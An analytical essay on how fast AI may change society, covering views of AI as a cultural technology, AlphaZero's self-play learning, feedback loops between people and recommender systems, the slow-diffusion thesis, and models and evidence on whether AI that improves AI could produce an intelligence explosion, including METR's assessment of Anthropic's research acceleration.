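Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are a new way for people to use what other people know, like writing, print and libraries, rather than agents in the making. They also compare the models to markets. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without having heard of it. A language model similarly compresses an enormous amount of text into probabilities of word sequences. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

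In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call AI another stage in the "Long Industrial Revolution". *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes Farrell as writing that the view of AI as a cultural technology "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". This view still allows for abrupt consequences. Farrell and colleagues say that advances in print helped bring about the French Revolution, and that seeing AI as a cultural technology should raise our estimate of its potential impact.

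Farrell and colleagues' boldest claim is that more data and computing power will not turn large models into intelligent agents. They accept that an artificial system might one day revise its picture of the world and choose new goals as people do, but in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from this. That judgement looks weaker now. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that a mathematician working with Claude has found the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Farrell and colleagues could reply that a person was involved and that the proof built on published mathematics, but the same is true of proofs by people. AI starts from human culture, but I don't see how that limits how fast or how far it can go.

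### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, is a good test of how much AI needs human culture, because it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. A separate copy of the program for each of the three games started with random settings and played against itself, searching through possible continuations before each move. Training then adjusted its neural network to predict which moves the search had favoured and who eventually won. As the network improved, so did the search, which then produced better examples for training the network.

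In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. By then it had played roughly 19 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 5,000 years. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. It had also independently discovered the 12 openings that people play most often.

The designers had supplied a good deal:

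- the rules, which the program used to look ahead and to score finished games
- the general search method
- a network whose layout matched the grid of the board
- settings based on the usual number of legal moves and the typical length of a game
- 5,000 specialised chips to play the training games, and 64 more to train the network

They did not supply opening theory, the values of the pieces or any advice on what makes a position good.

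In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) rejects DeepMind's description of its Go program as learning from a blank slate, because programmers with long experience of computer Go built in the search and the layers that recognise a pattern anywhere on the board. He suspects that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which had much less built in, would have failed at Go.

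Later work answered part of this objection. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) traces what each program in the series could do without:

| Program | Learned from human games | Looked ahead using supplied rules | Played |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | no | yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | no | no | Go, chess, shogi, Atari games |

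MuZero learned its own model of how each game works and used it to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, found that it matched AlphaZero at all three board games. They still had to provide the search method, the network design and a signal indicating who had won.

AlphaZero also had weaker predecessors. Silver and colleagues mention programs that learned the values of chess pieces by playing against themselves, and another, Meep, that also trained by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against human international masters.

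So AlphaZero needed decades of computer science but not centuries of chess knowledge. The time people took to develop a skill is therefore a poor guide to how long a machine will need. AlphaZero did improve gradually from random to superhuman play, but it took an afternoon. Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because it has exact rules and a computer can quickly play millions of games with an undisputed winner, whereas nobody can score a business plan or a research programme that way.

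### When people and algorithms change each other

Even if AGI develops from precursors, society may not be ready for it, just as many microbes were not ready for oxygen. Unlike oxygen, AI changes in response to what people do. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) studies this mainly in recommender systems, which suggest products, songs or routes. People's choices become the system's training data, and its suggestions then influence their next choices, which become new training data.

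Such a loop can turn a small chance difference into a large one. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have recorded 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Every day a program sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and the patrol finds five crimes there. After 30 days, the first district has 161 recorded crimes and the second still has 10. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation with this type of fault. It was corrected by making patrols less likely to return as the crimes they discovered entered the data.

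The effects of a loop can also be hard to judge from a single point in time. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, using real records from Amazon and Last.fm to set up the model. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to consume a wider variety of things, which could have suggested that recommendations were broadening their tastes. But when the researchers held that rate fixed and tracked consumption over time, each simulated person's variety fell under every recommender they tested.

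When two things coevolve, one can adapt faster than the other. In 2017 navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. The apps could redirect traffic within minutes, but the town did not close its side streets to outsiders at rush hour until the following January.

### The case for slow diffusion

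*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adjust. "Normal" here means comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. The paper distinguishes invention, which produces more capable models, from innovation, which turns models into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt them. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, still has to connect it to patient records, retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

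Narayanan told O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that buying more chips can't speed up that change. In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

The economy has so far behaved much as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. In May 2026 they cited evidence from the journalist Derek Thompson, who had taken up their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

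This is reasonable evidence about the models companies had been using up to then, but much weaker evidence about AGI, because the same figures could appear shortly before AI became good enough to take over whole jobs. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that gradual effects do not by themselves make a technology normal. Electricity also could not rewire a factory, whereas an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and train the staff who use it. This difference could matter a great deal, although an AI system cannot so easily change the law or make a patient trust it.

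*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns readers not to adopt the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not make them abandon it. Makrehchi suggests a better test. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years, that favours continuity, and if AI overwhelms them within months, that favours a break. Thompson's figures point to continuity for the labour market as a whole, but AI could still overwhelm another institution.

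### Harms that need no adoption

Computer security could be such a case. Williams notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software in 2026. More computing power can speed up the search for flaws, but repair is still slow because someone has to confirm each report and write a fix that breaks nothing else, and then every user has to install it. If AI found 100 serious flaws a week and maintainers could fix 60, more than 2,000 would be unfixed after a year. Maintainers can also use AI, but a fix doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it.

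Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect against attackers, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow change gives a company's employees more time to find other work, but it can also help attackers by leaving the company's computers vulnerable for longer.

They propose to counter misuse with resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society. They doubt that governments could long keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can catch up with the leading models within months.

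I find this persuasive as a criticism of relying on secrecy, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their view. Building resilience requires governments and companies to change quickly, and the case for slow diffusion is that they rarely do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain of "sclerosis in the federal government". Early access for defenders, which they favour, would help by giving more time to prepare, but only if the defenders use it.

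Williams describes a wider version of the worry, in which AI soon far surpasses people and compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. He sympathises with sceptics who doubt it will happen this fast, but points out that their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

### A social singularity before AGI

Society might also change abruptly before AGI arrives, simply because people expect it to arrive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) defines a "social singularity" as a break in how society behaves that comes from anticipating a technological singularity. People act as though the threshold were already near or inevitable, and their response becomes strong enough to redirect AI.

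Jedlička criticizes a group of scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI while society puts up little resistance. These scenarios leave out how expectations can change what happens. In a bank run, for example, a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A widely believed forecast of AGI might instead provoke restrictions that prevent it. Expectations could also speed AI up, for instance if rival governments each feared that the other would reach AGI first.

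The response could be sudden even if opinion shifted slowly. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose 1978 model shows how. In the model, 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person needed two others instead of one and everyone else stayed the same, the first person would riot alone, even though an opinion poll would hardly distinguish the two crowds.

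The historical evidence for a social singularity is mixed. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, corrupted training data and, in Hollywood, gone on strike to demand limits on its use. Jedlička thinks these protests are too small to stop AI but could grow, partly because many threatened workers are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

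The paper gives no probability for any of this. Under its definition, protest counts as a social singularity only once it has changed the course of AI, so observers may be able to identify the turning point only afterwards. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because people can pass laws about a machine before anyone has built it. Earlier life, such as the microbes exposed to oxygen from cyanobacteria, had no comparable way to prepare.

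## Whether AI that improves AI would turn gradual progress into an explosion

If AI systems build better AI systems, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and steady progress might become an intelligence explosion. This feedback within AI research could be faster than the feedback between AI and society, which is limited by how quickly people change their laws and habits.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

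Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, as Ord quotes him. Better designs do follow from that assumption, but an explosion also requires the improvements to stay large and arrive quickly. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever 25% better than the first.

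The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill this gap in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument goes:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
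3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. For premise 2, Chalmers argued that people will probably build AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve, such as programming or machine learning. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because trying harder does not make the children cleverer.

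Premise 3 depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the percentage gains never shrink, and intelligence would increase a thousandfold in about 73 generations.

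By "soon after", Chalmers meant within decades, so his conclusion could come true at a pace that a defender of the argument from precursors would call gradual. Arguing that there would be an explosion requires a further premise about speed.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that premise 3 assumes. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with one example. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person let Turing design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many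 of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

That seems right. The example cannot support a claim about growth through dozens of generations, so the thesis needs other evidence. Thorstad gives four reasons to expect that evidence to count against the thesis.

**Ideas become harder to find.** Researchers make the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more work. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept chips improving only by spending far more on labour and capital.

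The chip figures can also support the other side. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while the research effort doubled only about four times (2⁴ is 16). Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. If the chips had done the research themselves, with output proportional to their transistors, that output would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the research. Thorstad can answer that the industry also needed factories costing billions, which clever design work can't replace. But whether a fall in research productivity is enough to stop a feedback loop depends on how steep the fall is.

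Bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up its own improvement. If the steps that take up nine tenths of a process's time became instant but the rest did not speed up, the whole process would be only ten times as fast, though a tenfold speedup in research would still be worrying. Building better hardware also takes mines, factories and power stations. People who expect an explosion usually reply that AI could improve its own software on existing chips. That would avoid the need for new hardware, but experiments would still take time to run.

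**Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat. Every growth process of this kind eventually reaches a limit. But Chalmers's conclusion requires only a finite level of intelligence, so a limit counts against it only if it is below that level, and nobody knows where the limit is.

**Weak returns from computing power.** Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that as computing power grew exponentially, performance improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

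For chess and Go, this result depends on the scale, since Elo ratings are logarithmic. This point does not apply to weather forecasts, and it leaves open which scale, if any, tracks the ability to do AI research.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that the rate of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by its difficulty. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by supposing that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, because computers had kept doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort. The eighteen-fold figure shows that the effort was far from constant.

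These objections seriously weaken the philosophical arguments, which offered little evidence for sustained growth. They don't show that such growth is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't claim they do.

### A model in which AI supplies the labour

Economists have a way to set growing difficulty against a growing workforce. The model that Ord describes began with the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

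dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress is slower than exponential.

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI can do research as well as people. Twice the efficiency means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the labour supply is L = C × A, where C is the computing power available. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

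dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the earlier growth equation, kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the same condition with a return parameter. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, which is λ/β in this model. Progress accelerates if the parameter is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

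Take a return parameter of 1.25, with no duplication of work. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 1.74 times as much work as the one before. But there is twice as much AI labour to do it, so it takes only 0.87 times as long. With a parameter of 0.8, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much work, and twice the labour takes 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the next ones take:

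| Doubling of efficiency | Months, if the parameter is 1.25 | Months, if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 14.3 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 20.2 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 24.0 |
| 6th | 6.0 | 28.5 |
| Total | 52 | 116 |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Ord's theorem rules that out if building a new system always takes some minimum time, but progress could still accelerate before that point. In the second case, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

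The real value is uncertain. The best data came from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. For the chess program Stockfish, the estimate was about 0.8. Eth and Davidson concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted the image recognition figure. They raised it because AI improves in more ways than training efficiency, and lowered it because an AI workforce would have to share a fixed supply of chips for its experiments. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

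Spreading the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale gives about a 58% chance of a value above 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These are informed guesses, because the data come from narrow fields in which humans did the research, and the parameter could fall as AI approaches the limits of efficiency.

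Ord's other reservation is that the model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because the chips run more and more AI researchers but none of them becomes cleverer. In one way this makes the model conservative, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But Ord doubts that even an unlimited number of such researchers would excel at everything, because performance might level off on problems whose answers a computer cannot check.

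### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until 2026, nobody outside the AI companies had looked closely at whether AI was improving AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

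Their main conclusion was the doubled pace mentioned earlier, which applies to well-specified tasks. On the company's version of the capabilities index, the pace rose by an estimated factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

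Faster AI progress doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the explanation. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

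Anthropic's own public estimate had been lower. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it said a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November, adds that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low.

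Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that the prospect of an intelligence explosion is part of what the industry promises investors. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

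The assessment is still the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. It is much weaker evidence of how strong the feedback is, because a single year at twice the old pace could come from a loop that keeps strengthening or from one that has already produced most of its gains. If some of the faster pace came from a one-off gain from larger models, which dprkay's analysis allows for, the loop would be weaker still.

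### From a doubled pace to a forecast

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps.

First, progress comes from both better software and more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit a year. To double total progress to four units a year without faster growth in compute, software would have to contribute three units, or improve three times as fast. The factor would be smaller if compute mattered less, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

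Second, software research needs chips for experiments as well as labour. If labour and chips matter equally, with output proportional to the square root of each, then producing two to three times the output with the same number of chips requires four to nine times the labour.

Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost from AI has to keep growing over the months just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day.

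Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. The agreement with Cotra's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because that figure could easily be half or double and people judge their own productivity badly. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

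Data on code output provide a second check. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, and in the second quarter its researchers each produced about eight times as much code as before. A July analysis from METR (2026) uses a standard economic model to estimate the effect on research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa, who wrote the analysis, notes that others at METR disagree. A commenter gives a reason the estimate could be too high. Their team now tests more product ideas in code because testing takes little effort, but it finds good ones about as often as before.

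Within days of METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could keep only one. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

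Several methods lie behind the forecast:

| What they extrapolate | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, at its recent rate | July to September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

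The methods do not independently confirm one another, because METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the forecasters and most of the other data come from one company. Anthropic's graph shows a rising share of tasks being automated, but these are the easier ones. The date of full automation depends on the hardest tasks, which may not follow the same trend. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, but doubt that these would change the conclusions.

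### The sceptics' case

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress. But Naam estimated in September that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

The neutron chain reaction in Fermi's pile had a strength of 1 at its threshold, the point at which it could sustain itself. Naam's loop is much weaker, with a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement would lead to another a tenth to a fifth as large, so the whole series would add only 11% to 25% to the original gain.

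Naam gives several reasons to think the feedback loop is weak. Developers have needed exponentially more resources to keep AI improving at the same pace, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Large gains in measures such as the amount of code AI writes lead to much smaller gains in the models themselves. Real research is also much messier than the benchmarks, as the short length of AI tasks inside OpenAI and Google suggests.

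Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, six weeks before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The findings don't strictly conflict, because a pace can double without runaway acceleration. In November Naam called it irresponsible for Anthropic to say it may soon reach a threshold of doubled progress while withholding the most compelling evidence. He acknowledges that his own estimate may also need correcting, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

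Arvind Narayanan objects that automating research tasks is not the same as automating the research process. A list of tasks, such as writing code, running an experiment and plotting the results, describes what researchers do once they have decided what is worth doing. If AI can do all of these with almost no time or effort, researchers will spend their time on whatever is left, such as choosing the question, noticing that a result is suspicious, or persuading colleagues to drop a failing approach. The list may omit these because they took up little time when everything else was slow.

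More research output also doesn't always produce more progress. Kapoor and Narayanan observe in *AI as Normal Technology* that the number of AI papers has been doubling about every two years, but that researchers crowd around popular ideas. For decades the field neglected neural networks, which turned out to be what worked. If a million AIs trained on the same papers did the research, they might crowd around popular ideas even more.

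This argument fits METR's finding that models do poorly at work that requires judgement. It would be much weaker if AI learned to choose good experiments, the skill that Lifland and colleagues extrapolate to a superhuman level in 2027. A person can also accept much of the sceptics' description of today's models and still expect an explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities, yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030.

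### What the two sides assume

Cotra and Naam agree that ideas become harder to find. Cotra infers that AI must already be giving researchers a very large boost, while Naam infers that the growing difficulty will absorb most of any boost. They disagree about how much each gain in capability speeds up research, which is close to what the return parameter measures. Naam's loop strength and Davidson's parameter are not on quite the same scale, but both have a threshold of 1, and Naam's figure is below Davidson and Houlden's range.

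A second disagreement is about whether labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In Cotra's model it partly can, because researchers with more time can design better experiments. In a stricter model, labour and chips are much harder to exchange, and output is the harmonic mean of the two. With the number of chips fixed, more labour then has these effects on research output:

| AI labour | Cotra's model | Stricter model |
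|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | no limit | never more than 2 times |

Under the stricter model, an explosion is impossible without more chips, however good the AI becomes. METR's finding is some evidence against this model. If AI has made software improve two to three times as fast, the speedup is already at or above the maximum that model allows, unless experiments now also need less computing power. But this conclusion is no more certain than the estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI is the main cause.

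The third disagreement is about what benchmarks measure. If AI systems that are good at well-specified tasks soon become good at choosing tasks too, the trend in test scores is a reasonable guide to when AI could take over research. If that judgement lags far behind, people will remain a bottleneck for years while scores keep rising. Data on how long research projects take, from first question to finished model, would help settle this, as would Anthropic's redacted evidence.

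### An explosion with a floor and a ceiling

Many accounts of an intelligence explosion leave out how it would end. Ord thinks the time it takes to build each new generation of AI would fall for a while and then reach a floor, as in the version of Solomonoff's story with a minimum cycle. That would give the explosion several phases:

- At first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
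- As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate itself rises, so growth is super-exponential.
- Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose each generation of AI is 50% better than the last on some measure, and people need a year to build one. AI then gradually cuts that time to two months and can cut it no further. Capability used to grow 1.5-fold a year and now grows about 11-fold (1.5⁶), so each year brings six years of progress at the old pace. Capability is still finite on every date, and each generation is still 50% better than the last.

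The ceiling might be far above human level or not far above today's models. Ord lists possible causes of a ceiling, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks, and the available training data, which lacks much of what people know but never write down. An explosion could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Growth might therefore be super-exponential for a while, closely fitting a hyperbola, and then stop well short of superintelligence.

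Because the floor matters so much, Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times. A falling generation time would be a more direct sign of this kind of explosion than rising test scores.

Such an explosion would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, because the generation time never approaches zero, just as a stick of dynamite releases a finite amount of energy in a finite time. The important question for people living through it is how much AI changes before they can respond. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. In the introduction to Naam's essay, Smith argues that AI is improving so fast that it will probably be strongly superhuman at most things without an explosion.

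If each generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the last, the time between generations determines how much AI improves while a legislature spends two years passing a law. With one generation a year, AI becomes 2.25 times as capable before the law passes. With one every two months, it becomes about 130 times as capable, although each of the twelve systems built in that time is still only 1.5 times as capable as the one before it.
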